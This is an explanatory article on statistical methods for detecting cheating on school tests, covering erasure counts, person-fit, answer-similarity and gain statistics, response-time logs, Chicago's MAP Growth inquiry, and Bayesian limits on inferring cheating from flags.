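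The state flagged a grade in a subject if at least 10 percent of its answer sheets had five or more wrong-to-right erasures. The average sheet had less than one. After the district tightened security in 2012, reading and math scores both fell at 51 of the 53 schools. At Philadelphia Military Academy at Elverson, the share of 11th-graders proficient in math fell by 71 percentage points, from 96 percent. The pupils tested before and after the change were different, and Herold and Mezzacappa give no figures for unsuspected schools, but ordinary variation could hardly explain a fall that large.

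The state inspector general investigated only 11 of the schools and obtained some confessions. The state left another 20 to the district, which was short of money and relied on a law firm working for free. By the summer of 2012, the firm had contacted only a handful of those schools. The remaining 22 were a lower priority, and sources said nobody had questioned their staff. They included F.S. Edmonds Elementary, which had erasure flags in 23 of 24 possible cases over three years and whose scores then fell by almost 50 points.

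## Statistics for unlikely answers, matching answers and improbable gains

By 2014, Washington was flagging groups of pupils whose answers were unusual for their ability or whose scores had risen far more than average. Statisticians have refined both methods, along with tests for matching answers, since Jacob and Levitt's Chicago study, which used simple versions of all three. Person-fit statistics measure how well a pupil's right and wrong answers fit the pupil's ability. Answer-similarity statistics measure whether two pupils give the same answers more often than chance would explain, and gain statistics compare a group's scores with its past results.

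### Answers that don't suit the pupil

Person-fit statistics start from an item response model, which gives the chance that a pupil of a certain ability will answer a certain question correctly. The simplest version, the Rasch model, puts the pupil's ability (θ) and the question's difficulty (β) on one scale:

P = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β))

A pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73 percent if the pupil's ability is one point above the difficulty and 27 percent if it is one point below. Testing programs estimate the difficulties from all pupils' answers, then estimate each pupil's ability from that pupil's answers.

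One of the most popular person-fit statistics is l_z:

l_z = Σ(X − P)w / √(Σw²P(1 − P)), where w = log(P / (1 − P))

X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight w is positive for questions the pupil will probably get right and negative for those the pupil will probably miss. A large negative l_z means the answers are a poor fit for the pupil's ability.

Suppose a pupil's chances of answering each of five questions correctly are 90, 80, 50, 20 and 10 percent, and the pupil gets two right. The table shows how much each question adds to the formula's numerator, depending on which two the pupil got right.

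| Chance of a right answer | Weight | If the two easiest are right | If the two hardest are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.22 | −1.98 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.28 | −1.11 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −1.39 | 0.28 | −1.11 |
| 10% | −2.20 | 0.22 | −1.98 |
| Total | | about 1.0 | about −6.2 |
| l_z (total divided by 1.22) | | 0.8 | −5.1 |

The total score is the same in both cases, but only the second pattern is strange. On a bell curve, a value as low as −5.1 would occur about once in 5 million. This greatly understates the chance on a five-question test, where an honest pupil would miss both easy questions and get both hard ones right 1 time in 2,500 (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1). The bell curve is much more accurate for long tests.

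Even on long tests, though, l_z is usually too cautious. The formula treats the pupil's ability as known, when in practice it is an estimate from the same answers. The estimate shifts toward whatever the pupil did, which makes the answers look less surprising than they should. Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001, and Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives it more simply. For the Rasch model, the corrected quantity under the square root is

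Σw²P(1 − P) − [ΣwP(1 − P)]² / ΣP(1 − P)

On a long test with equal numbers of questions that a student has a 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent chance of answering correctly, the correction would turn an l_z of −2 into about −3.

Honest pupils can have a low l_z for many reasons. Uçar and Doğan (2026), in *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests*, list careless mistakes, lucky guesses and able pupils overthinking simple questions. A child who was ill when the class covered an easy topic could also have a low l_z. Psychologists use l_z to find people who fill in surveys carelessly, according to *Careless responding detection revisited*. Earlier studies that Uçar and Doğan cite found that l_z flagged too many honest people of low ability.

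The statistic also misses cheating when a teacher corrects nearly every answer on a sheet, because the pupil then looks very able and the answers fit that ability well.

### Answers that match too often

Similarity statistics can detect some of this cheating, because pupils who received the same answers will agree with one another. The best-known one is ω, which Wollack introduced in 1997. It counts the questions on which two pupils chose the same option, right or wrong, and compares the count with what one would expect if the suspected copier had worked alone:

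ω = (M − Σπ) / √(Σπ(1 − π))

M is the number of matching answers. For each question, π is the chance that the suspected copier would have picked the other pupil's answer without copying. An extended item response model estimates the probability of each option, including the wrong ones. If a test has 40 questions and π is 50 percent on each, the expected number of matches is 20, with a standard deviation of 3.16. A pair with 32 matches is 12 above the expected number, so ω is 12 divided by 3.16, or 3.8. If the number of matches followed a bell curve, an ω at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 14,000 pairs.

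The generalized binomial test uses an exact calculation instead of the bell curve. It adds the probabilities of every combination of matches and mismatches with at least 32 matches, which here comes to about 1 in 11,000. It also treats the two pupils alike, while ω requires the investigator to decide who copied from whom. Suppose each pupil has a 70 percent chance of choosing the right option and a 10 percent chance of choosing each of three wrong ones. Both will choose the right answer 49 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 3 percent of the time, so the chance of a match is 52 percent.

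M4, a statistic developed by Dennis Maynes, counts a pair's shared right answers and shared wrong answers separately. For this question, it would use probabilities of 49 percent for a shared right answer, 3 percent for a shared wrong answer and 48 percent for different answers. It then measures how unusual the pair's two totals are together.

It makes sense to separate shared wrong answers from shared right ones because a shared wrong answer is usually much stronger evidence of copying. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of how to detect answers copied from AI assistants, uses a general rule that weights each match by the logarithm of a ratio, its probability under copying divided by its probability in honest work. If 80 percent of similar pupils get a question right, a shared right answer is at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as likely under copying. If only 5 percent choose a particular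 wrong option, sharing it is up to 20 times as likely. By this rule, it would take more than 13 such right answers to provide as much evidence as that one wrong answer. A shared right answer can also be strong evidence if the question is so hard that few pupils get it right.

*The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying* (1998) points out that an index that counts only shared mistakes can't detect copying from someone with no wrong answers. For the same reason, it would miss a teacher who worked from a correct answer key. It works better on a case like the suspected Chicago class, where three of the nine answers that most pupils shared were wrong.

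Classmates can also make the same mistakes without anyone cheating. If a teacher explains a rule incorrectly, 20 pupils may choose the same wrong option. Friends who study together may do the same.

The best test of these statistics' error rates is in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014), which used 12 national exams that Colombian fifth- and ninth-graders sat in 2009. For each exam, the researchers picked 100,000 pairs of pupils from different rooms, who couldn't have copied from each other, and set each statistic to flag 1 pair in 1,000. The usual version of ω flagged between 0.5 and 1.1 per 1,000, depending on the exam. A symmetric, exact version, much like the generalized binomial test, flagged between 0.4 and 1.2. They then altered some answers to simulate copying. Among the versions that kept false positives near the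 target, ω caught the most copying.

These rates are reassuring for pupils from different rooms but probably too low for classmates. Comparing pupils from different rooms ruled out copying, but it also excluded most pairs who shared a teacher. A fairer check would compare classmates in classes that researchers were sure were honest, if secure retests could identify such classes, as they might.

Colombia's testing agency uses similarity statistics to choose whole rooms for a retest. If the statistic flags more than 60 percent of the pupils in a room, everyone there must retake the exam under stricter supervision. Romero and colleagues found far fewer such rooms in October 2009, when only a third of the pupils took the same subject at once, than in May, when every pupil did. One would expect this difference if the flags reflected copying, although different schools took the exams in May and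 October.

### Gains beyond the forecast

Person-fit and similarity statistics use the answers from one exam. Gain statistics require earlier scores, and the usual approach is a regression, which finds the line that best predicts this year's scores from last year's. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution used this method on Georgia's schools. A basic version for a class is

z = (actual average − predicted average) / √(τ² + σ²/n)

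where n is the number of pupils, σ is the standard deviation of individual pupils around the prediction, and τ measures how much honest classes differ because of teaching and other shared conditions. Suppose a class of 20 scores 12 points above its prediction, with σ at 15 points and τ at 5. Then z is 12/6.0, or 2.0. Without τ, it would be 3.6, and a fairly ordinary good class would look extraordinary.

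A Bayesian multilevel model uses the same quantities but estimates them for all classes together. It then pulls each class's result toward the average, especially if the class is small:

estimated effect = (actual average − predicted average) × τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

For the class of 20, the estimated effect is 69 percent of its 12-point lead over the forecast, or 8.3 points. For a class of five with the same lead, it would be only 36 percent, or 4.3 points, because one or two lucky children could account for much of the difference. The model also gives the probability that the true effect exceeds any given size. For the class of 20, the chance that it exceeds five points is about 88 percent. This is not the probability of cheating, because good teaching can also make a class do better than forecast.

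Similar models have been used both to evaluate school programs and to look for unusual results. Thum and Bhattacharya (2001), in *Detecting a change in school performance*, let each school's trend change at an unknown date, so that evaluators could see when a new program began to work. A sudden rise would look much the same whether it came from a new reading program or from a new principal who altered students' answers. Christiansen, Janssen and Bayes (2020), in *Screening for aberrant school performances in high-stakes assessments using in influential analysis*, predicted each school's shares of low and high achievers from earlier years, then looked for schools that departed from the prediction. Their method found schools whose results they had deliberately distorted in a simulation, and they also applied it in Peru. A screen for cheating must also avoid flagging schools that improved honestly.

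The forecast can be wrong. *Bayesian Modeling of School Effects Using Hierarchical Models with Smoothing Priors* tested and rejected several common ways of relating pupils' later scores to their earlier ones. If a model assumes a straight line when the true relationship is curved, it may forecast too little progress for weak pupils, and honest classes full of them will seem to have gained too much. New pupils or a change in the test can have the same effect.

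Even when the forecast is sound, good teaching can beat it, as the "gains only" classes in Chicago's retest seem to have shown.

### False flags among 7,000 honest classes

A cutoff that seems very strict for one class can be loose for a whole district. Suppose Chicago tests 7,000 classrooms, all of them honest, and an honest classroom has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flag. The expected number of flags is

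7,000 × 0.001 = 7

The chance of at least one class being flagged by chance alone is 99.9 percent. If the district runs a separate test in each of four subjects, it should expect about 28 such flags. An official who looks at only one of those classes will see odds of 1,000 to 1, but not the thousands of other tests that could have produced a flag.

False flags are a bigger problem for similarity statistics. Checking whether each pupil in a class of 30 copied from each of the others takes 30 × 29, or 870, comparisons. If each comparison has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false flag, an honest class will produce almost one on average.

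The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of even one false flag by the number of tests. To keep that chance at 5 percent for 7,000 classrooms, the district would flag a class only if its result had a probability below 0.05/7,000, or 1 in 140,000. On a bell curve, this raises the cutoff from 3.1 standard deviations to 4.3. The higher cutoff would miss many classes where cheating occurred. If cheating typically moved a class four standard deviations above average, the old cutoff would catch 82 percent of such classes and the new one 37 percent.

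The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less severe because it limits the share of flags that are false instead of trying to avoid every one. The district sorts its m results from the least likely to the most likely and finds the last one, in position i, whose probability is no more than

(i / m) × q

where q is the share of false flags it will accept. It flags that class and all those before it. With 7,000 classes and q at 5 percent, a lone flag would still have to meet the 1 in 140,000 standard, but the hundredth would need only 1 in 1,400. The reasoning is that if 100 classes pass that cutoff, when chance alone would produce about five, most of them probably aren't flukes.

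Neither correction helps if the original probabilities are wrong, as they were when Georgia's erasure rule treated classmates' erasures as independent. Romero and colleagues also warn that their use of Benjamini–Hochberg assumes pupils decide independently whether to copy, although poor supervision in one room could tempt many of them at once.

*Bayesian Checks on Cheating on Tests* (van der Linden and Lewis, 2015) proposes estimating the odds of cheating directly, as an alternative to ordinary significance tests. The method takes the odds of cheating before seeing the answers and multiplies them by how many times as likely the answers are with cheating as without it. If staff cheat in 2 percent of classes and a result is 100 times as likely when they do, the odds that they cheated are (2/98) × 100, or about 2 to 1. These odds are more useful to an investigator than a p-value of 1 in 1,000,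 but they depend on the base rate of cheating, which nobody knows precisely.

### What combining statistics gains

Requiring two statistics to flag a class can sharply reduce false positives. If each flags 1 in 100 honest classes and the two are independent, both will flag 1 in 10,000, or fewer than one class in 7,000. In practice they are rarely independent. If the second statistic also flags one in ten of the honest classes flagged by the first, the rate is 1 in 1,000, or seven false positives among 7,000 classes. Requiring both therefore helps most when the statistics have different innocent causes, as with Chicago's sudden gains and odd answers.

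Uçar and Doğan tested combinations of these statistics in simulated exams with 150 people and 30 questions, in which some weak pupils copied 10, 40 or 60 percent of a neighbor's answers. Alone, ω falsely flagged about three people in 150 even in its best condition. Screening people first with l_z or its corrected version reduced this to about one, and screening with a Kullback–Leibler index, which measures how far apart two estimates of a person's ability are, reduced it to almost none. Using that index and then the generalized binomial test also detected the most copying.

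A school might not detect copying as well as the researchers did in their simulation. They chose the cutoff for the Kullback–Leibler index with software designed for cases where it is known who copied, which a school screening its own pupils doesn't know. The simulated copiers also behaved much more predictably than real ones would.

Ranger, Schmidt and Wolgast (2020), in *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education*, instead gave real students a mock psychology exam, and had some of them see the questions in advance or work together. They then combined 18 indicators in a classification tree, which sorts people with a series of yes-or-no rules. It cleared 99 percent of the honest students but caught only 42 percent of the cheats. The most useful indicator was the number of times a student changed an answer, not a person-fit or similarity statistic. These methods are hard to apply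 to a small university exam because nobody has tested the questions beforehand, but an ordinary classroom test would be no easier.

### Comparisons on real cases

Cizek and Wollack (2017) had contributors to their *Handbook of quantitative methods for detecting cheating on tests* apply their methods to common datasets so that the methods would be easier to compare. One dataset came from a 170-question professional licensing exam. The testing program had combined data analysis with an investigation to identify 41 likely cheaters and 64 questions that had probably leaked.

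*Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (Chen, Lu and Moustaki, 2019) later used results from 1,624 people who took this exam. Most earlier methods required knowing which questions had leaked. The paper's method looks for people with advance knowledge and leaked questions together, by adding a constant to the Rasch model whenever such a person answers a leaked question. The table shows how well different evidence separated the cases the program had identified from the rest, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

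| Evidence | Finding likely cheats | Finding leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers | 0.552 | 0.524 |
| Average response time | 0.717 | 0.606 |
| Model using answers | 0.868 | 0.836 |
| Model using answers and times | 0.892 | 0.867 |

A high score was almost useless as a sign of cheating, but the pattern of right answers was quite informative. From answers alone, the model flagged 46 people with a 5 percent limit on false discoveries and 25 with a 1 percent limit. The program's list may have missed some cheats. It also came partly from data analysis, so some of its agreement with the model may only show that two statistical methods detected the same things. Chen and colleagues recommend using the results for initial screening, not final decisions.

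Machine-learning methods can search for patterns that nobody has written into a formula, but they usually need examples of known cheating, which are scarce. In the licensing data, a program that labeled everyone honest would be right 97 percent of the time but catch no cheats. *Exploration of the Stacking Ensemble Machine Learning Algorithm for Cheating Detection* addresses this by resampling the data to bring the numbers of cheats and honest test-takers closer together, then combining the predictions of several models. *An Ensemble Learning Approach Based on TabNet and Machine Learning Models* compares 12 models, from simple regression to a deep neural network. In such comparisons, the share of cheats caught at a fixed false-positive rate is much more informative than overall accuracy.

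Some newer methods don't need known cases of cheating. *Few and Different* (2025) looks for people who saw the questions early by using isolation forests, which repeatedly split the data at random. Unusual people are separated from the rest after only a few splits. *A Changepoint Rule for Determining Bicluster Retention Cutoffs in Cheating Detection* (2026) covers a method for finding groups of people who share odd answers to some of the questions. This could suit a classroom where a teacher altered one part of the test, but an analyst must still decide how many groups to keep. Kamalov, Sulieman and Santandreu Calonge (2021), in *Machine learning based approach to exam cheating detection*, apply a neural network to the older idea of improbable gains, comparing a student's final exam with earlier coursework. All three methods detect unusual results, so they can also flag a student who improved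 by starting to study.

Other recent work tries to limit the effect of cheating on scores during the exam itself. An adaptive test chooses each question based on the person's answers so far, so the ability of someone who has seen a few questions beforehand can quickly be overestimated. *A new method for cheating detection during computerized adaptive testing* (Bungaro, Matteucci and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate person fit during the test. In simulations, this made the ability estimates for cheaters much more accurate without affecting those for honest people.

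Most of these newer studies concern individual test takers who copied or saw the questions early. A teacher who changes 20 answer sheets leaves a different pattern, so a model trained on the licensing exam might miss it. To train one for schools, a district would need data from many classes where it knew whether staff had cheated.

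## Timing and answer-change records from computer tests

When pupils take a test on a computer, staff have no paper answer sheets to alter after school. In Indonesia, scores fell sharply when exams moved to computers. But an adult in the room can still tell a pupil the answer, and a teacher can still drill a class on leaked questions. Computers have also created new opportunities to cheat, because some programs let staff pause a test, restart it or continue it another day.

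In return, the computer can record what happened and when. The table gives some records that an investigator might examine.

| Record | Possible sign of cheating | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | Right answers within seconds, or after very long waits | Lucky guesses or careful work |
| Pauses | Many short pauses at hard questions | Bathroom breaks or a bad connection |
| Restarts | Second attempts only for pupils who did badly | Illness during the first attempt |
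| Changed answers | Many pupils correcting the same answer at the same moment | A reminder to check a certain page |
| Time of day | Answers entered after pupils have gone home | A make-up session or a wrong clock |

Restarts can raise a school's average even if every answer is honest. *Guidance for Administering MAP Growth Assessments to Improve Measurement Accuracy* (2019), from NWEA, the maker of the MAP Growth test, describes a principal who automatically retests every pupil whose spring score misses a growth target. Pupils who were unlucky the first time tend to improve, while those who were lucky aren't retested and keep their scores. NWEA considers this practice inappropriate and limits its benefit by counting the more precise of the two scores, not the higher one.

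A log of changed answers can be more informative than an erasure count because it includes timing. If 20 pupils change question 31 from B to D within the same minute, somebody may have announced the answer. On paper, the same changes would look like 20 separate corrections. Adaptive tests provide less of this evidence because they usually don't let pupils return to earlier questions.

### Right answers given too quickly

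A pupil who has already seen a question may answer it before there is time to read it. To judge how fast is too fast, statisticians often use a lognormal model:

log T = β − τ + ε

T is the time in seconds, β is how long the question usually takes (on the log scale), τ is the pupil's speed, and ε is random variation. The model uses logarithms because response times are skewed, since they can't fall below zero but a few pupils will take several minutes.

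Suppose a question usually takes 50 seconds, so β is 3.91. A fairly quick pupil with a τ of 0.2 has an expected log time of 3.71, or about 41 seconds. The pupil answers correctly in four seconds, which has a log of 1.39. If ε has a standard deviation of 0.5, the answer is about 4.65 standard deviations faster than expected:

(1.39 − 3.71) / 0.5 ≈ −4.65

If ε follows a bell curve, a pupil working normally would answer that fast about once in 600,000 times. NWEA more simply labels an answer a rapid guess if it takes less than a tenth of other pupils' average time, such as under six seconds when the average is 60. NWEA's *Testing Tips for MAP Growth* (2019) explains that a pupil who answers this fast can't have viewed the whole question.

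The pupil in the example almost certainly didn't read the question, but that is poor evidence of cheating, because a blind guess among four choices is right a quarter of the time. A run of fast, correct answers is much more suspicious. If a pupil answers ten questions within a few seconds each, guessing should produce two or three right answers, and would produce nine or more about once in 34,000 tries.

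A pupil who answers very quickly may have seen the questions in legitimate practice material. On a test that allows pupils to go back, the pupil may also have read a question earlier and returned to answer it. If the program times only the last visit, that answer would look impossibly fast.

Pupils also speed up when time is short. *A Latent Variable Model with Change-Points and Its Application to Time Pressure* (2024) notes that a time limit can lead people to respond without processing the questions. These rushed answers should be right about as often as guesses, which helps distinguish them from the answers of people who knew the questions in advance.

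More recent work refines the measurement of speed. *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (2026) uses a measure of shared information to identify rapid responses, while *A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (2026) allows each person's response times to change at a different point. A change of pace is still ambiguous, since a pupil might speed up after losing interest or after reaching a block of leaked questions. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (Hwangbo and Park, 2026) describes modeling the timing and content of people's actions together as an open problem.

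Chen and colleagues studied a licensing exam on which the likely cheats had probably seen questions early. Average response time was a moderately good sign of cheating by itself but added little to a model that already used the answers. Timing may work differently when a teacher helps during the exam, because waiting for help usually slows a pupil down.

### Long tests and frequent pauses in Chicago

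Chicago began requiring the MAP Growth test in the 2012–13 school year. The test is adaptive and untimed, with up to 53 questions, and pupils nationally averaged about an hour. The results affected promotion in third, sixth and eighth grade, and seventh-graders' scores counted toward admission to selective high schools. Test results also determined 20 percent of reading and math teachers' evaluations, 35 percent of principals' evaluations and 60 percent of an elementary school's rating, according to *OIG Performance Review*, a presentation to the Chicago Board of Education by its Office of Inspector General.

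Nicholas Schuler, the inspector general, began looking into the test after years of complaints about cheating, many of them anonymous, according to Chalkbeat's *A test with no time limit* (2020). His staff analyzed 320,561 reading and math tests that pupils in grades 3 to 8 took in spring 2018. They found that 25.8 percent of tests took at least twice the national average time, and 7.6 percent took at least three times the average. About 30 percent lasted more than one day. Their February 2020 report is reprinted in the Chicago Board of Education Office of Inspector General's *2020 Annual Report* (2021). Chalkbeat reported that 36 percent of tests took at least twice the average time, apparently because it added overlapping groups.

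About 3 percent of schools accounted for a fifth of the tests that took at least three times as long as the national average. Average test times had risen every year since 2016, most steeply in seventh grade, where scores affected high-school admission.

The pauses also let pupils skip questions they didn't know. When a proctor (the adult supervising the exam) paused a test, the program replaced the question on the screen with another of similar difficulty, which was meant to stop pupils from looking up the answer during the break. A question left unanswered for 25 minutes generally timed out and was replaced too.

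An adaptive test aims for pupils to get about half the questions right. If a pupil has a 50 percent chance of knowing the answer to each question and is allowed three replacements, the chance of getting at least one question the pupil can answer is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 percent. One pupil told investigators that his proctor would pause the reading test up to three times in a row to get a different question, WTTW News reported.

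About 4 percent of tests had five or more pauses. The share rose from 1.7 percent in third grade to about 7 percent in seventh and eighth. In one eighth-grade math test, the pupil answered 53 questions over three days, while another 29 were paused or timed out. On the last day, the test was paused 14 times in under two hours, each time too briefly to count as a time-out. NWEA's official duration was 4 hours and 25 minutes, but the time from first question to last on each day added up to 8 hours and 46 minutes. The official figure left out time spent on questions the pupil never answered, so the durations in the report understate how long some pupils spent testing.

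Schuler's staff then compared each pupil's gain since 2017 with the gains of pupils in the same grade and subject who had started with the same score. They called a gain unusually high if it was at least two standard deviations above average.

| Spring 2018 tests | Share of tests | Share with unusually high gains |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 100% | 1.9% |
| Took 5 to 6 hours | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Took more than 6 hours | 0.5% | more than 11% |
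| Had 5 to 9 pauses | 3.5% | nearly 5% |
| Had 10 or more pauses | 0.5% | about 8 to 9% |

To find out why, the staff interviewed 20 pupils and 10 teachers, almost all from schools with unusual results. Some pupils described proctors who rephrased questions or signaled that an answer was wrong. Others said proctors had them copy hard questions and the answer choices onto scratch paper, which the proctors then collected. A former pupil told investigators that two proctors in fourth-grade math would bring up a new question on request and nod or shake their heads to give clues. The reading test had different proctors, who didn't let pupils ask for new questions. These interviews are good evidence that some proctors broke the rules, but we can't tell from them how many did.

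### The dispute over the correlation

Chicago Public Schools replied with its own analysis in *OIG Performance Review NWEA Administration* (2020), which reports a correlation of 0.195 between a test's duration and the pupil's gain, and 0.078 between pauses and gains. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The district treated anything below 0.3 as little or no correlation and concluded that neither durations nor pauses were related to high gains.

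That conclusion was too strong. Both correlations were weak, but with so many tests they were very unlikely to be due to chance. The overall correlation can also be weak when a few extreme tests show a large effect. Only 1.4 percent of tests lasted more than five hours. At the citywide rate, about 80 of them would have had unusually high gains, but the report's figures imply that at least 390 did. Gregory Cizek, a testing expert at the University of North Carolina, told the inspector general's office that the district's kind of analysis "masks the relationship" and that the office's charts showed a strong one.

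The district also calculated the correlations using only the tests with unusually high gains, and got 0.041 for duration and 0.021 for pauses. This shows that among pupils with very large gains, those who took longer didn't gain much more. The correlations can't show whether long tests were more likely to produce a very large gain.

The district's argument about causes was stronger. Its research director, Jeff Broom, stressed that the inspector general had not shown a causal relationship, according to WTTW News' *CPS*, and Schuler's report said so too. Pupils who try harder may both take longer and learn more. Pupils who have improved a lot also get harder questions on an adaptive test, and those questions may take longer to answer. It is harder to think of an innocent reason why pausing would raise scores. However, a pupil who worked slowly over several days would accumulate some pauses,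 because the records counted each overnight break as one.

NWEA largely shared the inspector general's concerns. It warned that very long tests could make comparisons with national norms inaccurate, and that pausing a test to get a new question could invalidate a score. But it couldn't say how long was too long because it hadn't studied this. In its 2019 guidance, it avoided calling any practice "cheating" because the word can imply a violation of the law.

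Several school board members objected to that word at their February 2020 meeting. Elizabeth Todd-Breland called it a serious accusation and said she didn't see the evidence, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago district defends academic record as inspector general presents critical report*. Schuler answered that ruling out cheating would be naive, but that the test's validity was in question even without it.

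District officials also pointed to research by Sean Reardon of Stanford, who found that Chicago's pupils improved faster than those in 96 percent of other urban districts between 2009 and 2014. That study didn't use MAP scores, so it is good evidence of real progress in those years, but it can't show whether particular schools inflated their results in 2018. Reardon called Schuler's report "a troubling finding", according to Chalkbeat's *9 things to know as Chicago reconsiders its high-stakes test, the NWEA* (2020).

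### Extra time and missing records

Some pupils with disabilities are entitled to extra time or frequent breaks, but this didn't explain Chicago's long tests. About 23 percent of tests taken by pupils in special education lasted more than two hours, compared with 34 percent of other pupils' tests. Extra time could still explain an individual long test.

Chicago's rules at the time let every pupil take as long as they wanted, over several days. A test could take five hours because the pupil read slowly, was an anxious seventh-grader hoping for a place at a selective school, or had a proctor who kept hinting at the answers. Even a complete log of clicks would not record a nod or a whisper, or prove who was at the keyboard.

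The district didn't have a complete log. NWEA's standard data file didn't identify the proctor or record how many times a test had been paused, who had paused it, or the dates the pupil worked on it. NWEA could supply pause counts and dates in a custom report, but that report didn't distinguish proctors' pauses from time-outs. The district's own auditors had suggested in 2018 that it use pause data to find unusual results, but it had not done so.

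### New rules without a retest

Schuler's office described its work as a performance review, not a cheating investigation, and didn't sustain a case against anyone. NWEA had suggested retesting pupils whose tests took too long or had too many pauses. The office thought large numbers of retests would be hard to manage so near the end of the school year, and it didn't report retesting any of the pupils with unusual results.

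A small retest would have been more practical. The district had retested 117 classes in 2002, and only 218 of the tests taken in 2018 had 20 or more pauses. Outsiders could have given the pupils who took those tests, and a comparison group, a second test within weeks, with a time limit and no replacement questions. By the fall of 2019, when the office submitted its review, more than a year of further lessons would have made the results hard to interpret.

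The district agreed to all the recommendations and hired Caveon to help carry them out. For the admissions tests in January 2021, it gave most pupils two two-hour sessions per subject. Pupils who ran out of time could have one retest. Proctors had to record the reason for every pause, and schools had to report who supervised each test. The district also added a warning to the security agreement that staff could lose their jobs for breaking the rules.

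The district had also planned to put a second teacher, with no stake in the scores, in charge of each spring exam. But it canceled the spring tests in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, and its MAP contract expired in June 2021, according to Chicago Public Schools. It therefore never gave another districtwide spring MAP test that could show whether the unusual gains would disappear under the new rules.

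## False accusations and standards of proof

In Chicago, the inspector general and some school board members disagreed about whether strange test records justified the word "cheating". Almost every flag raises the same difficulty, because it shows that a result would be unusual if the staff were honest, while an accuser needs to know how likely the staff are to have been honest, given the result. These two probabilities can be very different.

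### "One in 390 billion"

Wilson and colleagues wrote that a class seven standard deviations above Georgia's average had "only a one in 390 billion chance" of so many wrong-to-right erasures occurring randomly. This figure is the chance of such a count if pupils erased independently and nothing unusual happened in the room, and even a slight similarity between classmates would change it enormously. A reader could easily mistake it for the chance that the teacher is innocent.

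Even when a result is very unlikely to occur by chance, chance may still be the most likely explanation. According to Education Week (2011), statisticians told USA Today that the erasures at one Washington school in 2009 were less likely to occur by chance than winning the Powerball grand prize with a $1 ticket. People do win Powerball, and nobody concludes from the odds that they cheated, because hardly anyone manages to rig a lottery. A rare result points to cheating only if cheating explains it better than innocent causes do.

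With erasures, cheating often is the better explanation, since it is fairly common and easily produces dozens of corrections. But honest classes can also have many corrections for reasons other than chance. Suppose staff cheat in 5 percent of classes, and one in ten of those classes ends up more than seven standard deviations above average. Suppose also that one honest class in 10,000 does so because of an odd habit, such as marking rejected choices on the answer sheet and erasing them later. Out of a million classes, 5,000 where staff cheated and 95 honest ones would be above that threshold, so a class above it would have about a 1 in 54 chance of being honest. These inputs are invented, but they show that even rare innocent habits can put far more honest classes above the threshold than a bell curve would predict.

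Wilson and colleagues wrote that the erasure analysis shows only that something other than normal erasing took place, not that cheating was the cause. Even so, their expert, Gregory Cizek, compared the odds of teachers having extreme erasure counts in three subjects to the odds of everyone in a full Georgia Dome being seven feet tall.

At the criminal trial, Brian Jacob, who had helped design the Chicago retest, testified for the prosecution that one fourth-grade class at Dobbs Elementary had a 1 in 288 septillion chance of doing as well as it did, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The calculation compared the class's score with a prediction based on a test at the start of the school year. The chance that the prediction was badly wrong, perhaps because pupils hadn't tried on the earlier test, must be vastly greater than 1 in 288 septillion. The result is still very suspicious, but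 a juror can't use that figure as the chance of an innocent explanation.

### From a flag to a probability of cheating

Bayes' rule turns the first kind of probability into the second. In the formula, the vertical bar means "given":

P(cheating | flag) = P(flag | cheating) × P(cheating) / [P(flag | cheating) × P(cheating) + P(flag | honest) × P(honest)]

Take three illustrative inputs:

- Staff cheat in 5 percent of classrooms.
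- The method flags 60 percent of those classrooms.
- It also flags 2 percent of honest classrooms.

Then the chance that staff cheated in a flagged classroom is

(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.030 / 0.049 = 61%

In a district where staff cheated in 50 of 1,000 classrooms, the method would flag 30 of those 50 and 19 of the 950 honest ones. Nearly two in five flagged classrooms would be honest, even though the method clears 98 percent of honest classrooms.

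A retest can improve these odds. In Chicago, none of the 17 classes with large gains but ordinary answers fell by more than seven points in reading, while over 80 percent of the most suspicious classes did. Seventeen classes are too few to show that honest classes never fall that far. If 16 percent of honest classes did, the chance of seeing none among 17 would still be about 5 percent (0.84¹⁷). A cautious district should therefore allow for a false-alarm rate of up to 16 percent.

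Suppose the district retests all 49 flagged classrooms, and scores fall by more than seven points in 80 percent of those where staff cheated. The classrooms with these large drops would include 24 where staff cheated and about three honest ones, so the chance of cheating after both a flag and a large drop is about 89 percent. The remaining classrooms would include six where staff cheated and about 16 honest ones. Avoiding a large drop would therefore lower a flagged classroom's chance of cheating to 27 percent, still several times the original 5 percent.

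### How fragile the inputs are

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Chance of cheating after a flag | After a flag and a large drop |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 61% | 89% |
| Staff cheat in 1% of classrooms instead of 5% | 23% | 60% |
| Staff cheat in 20% of classrooms | 88% | 97% |
| The method flags 30% of classrooms where staff cheated instead of 60% | 44% | 80% |
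| It flags 5% of honest classrooms instead of 2% | 39% | 76% |
| 60% of classrooms where staff cheated fall on the retest instead of 80% | 61% | 86% |
| 30% of honest classrooms fall on the retest instead of 16% | 61% | 81% |
| 1 in 18 honest classrooms falls on the retest | 61% | 96% |

The base rate of cheating matters most and is hard to know. Jacob and Levitt's yearly estimate for Chicago falls to 1 to 2 percent for any one exam, the better starting point for a district that checks a single exam. These estimates also rely on the same kind of answer patterns used to flag classrooms. No single rate suits every school. If three teachers in a building have confessed, 5 percent is probably too low for another classroom there.

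The 60 and 2 percent figures are close to what Jacob and Levitt's simulation gave for one moderate kind of cheating, and real classrooms may differ from simulated ones.

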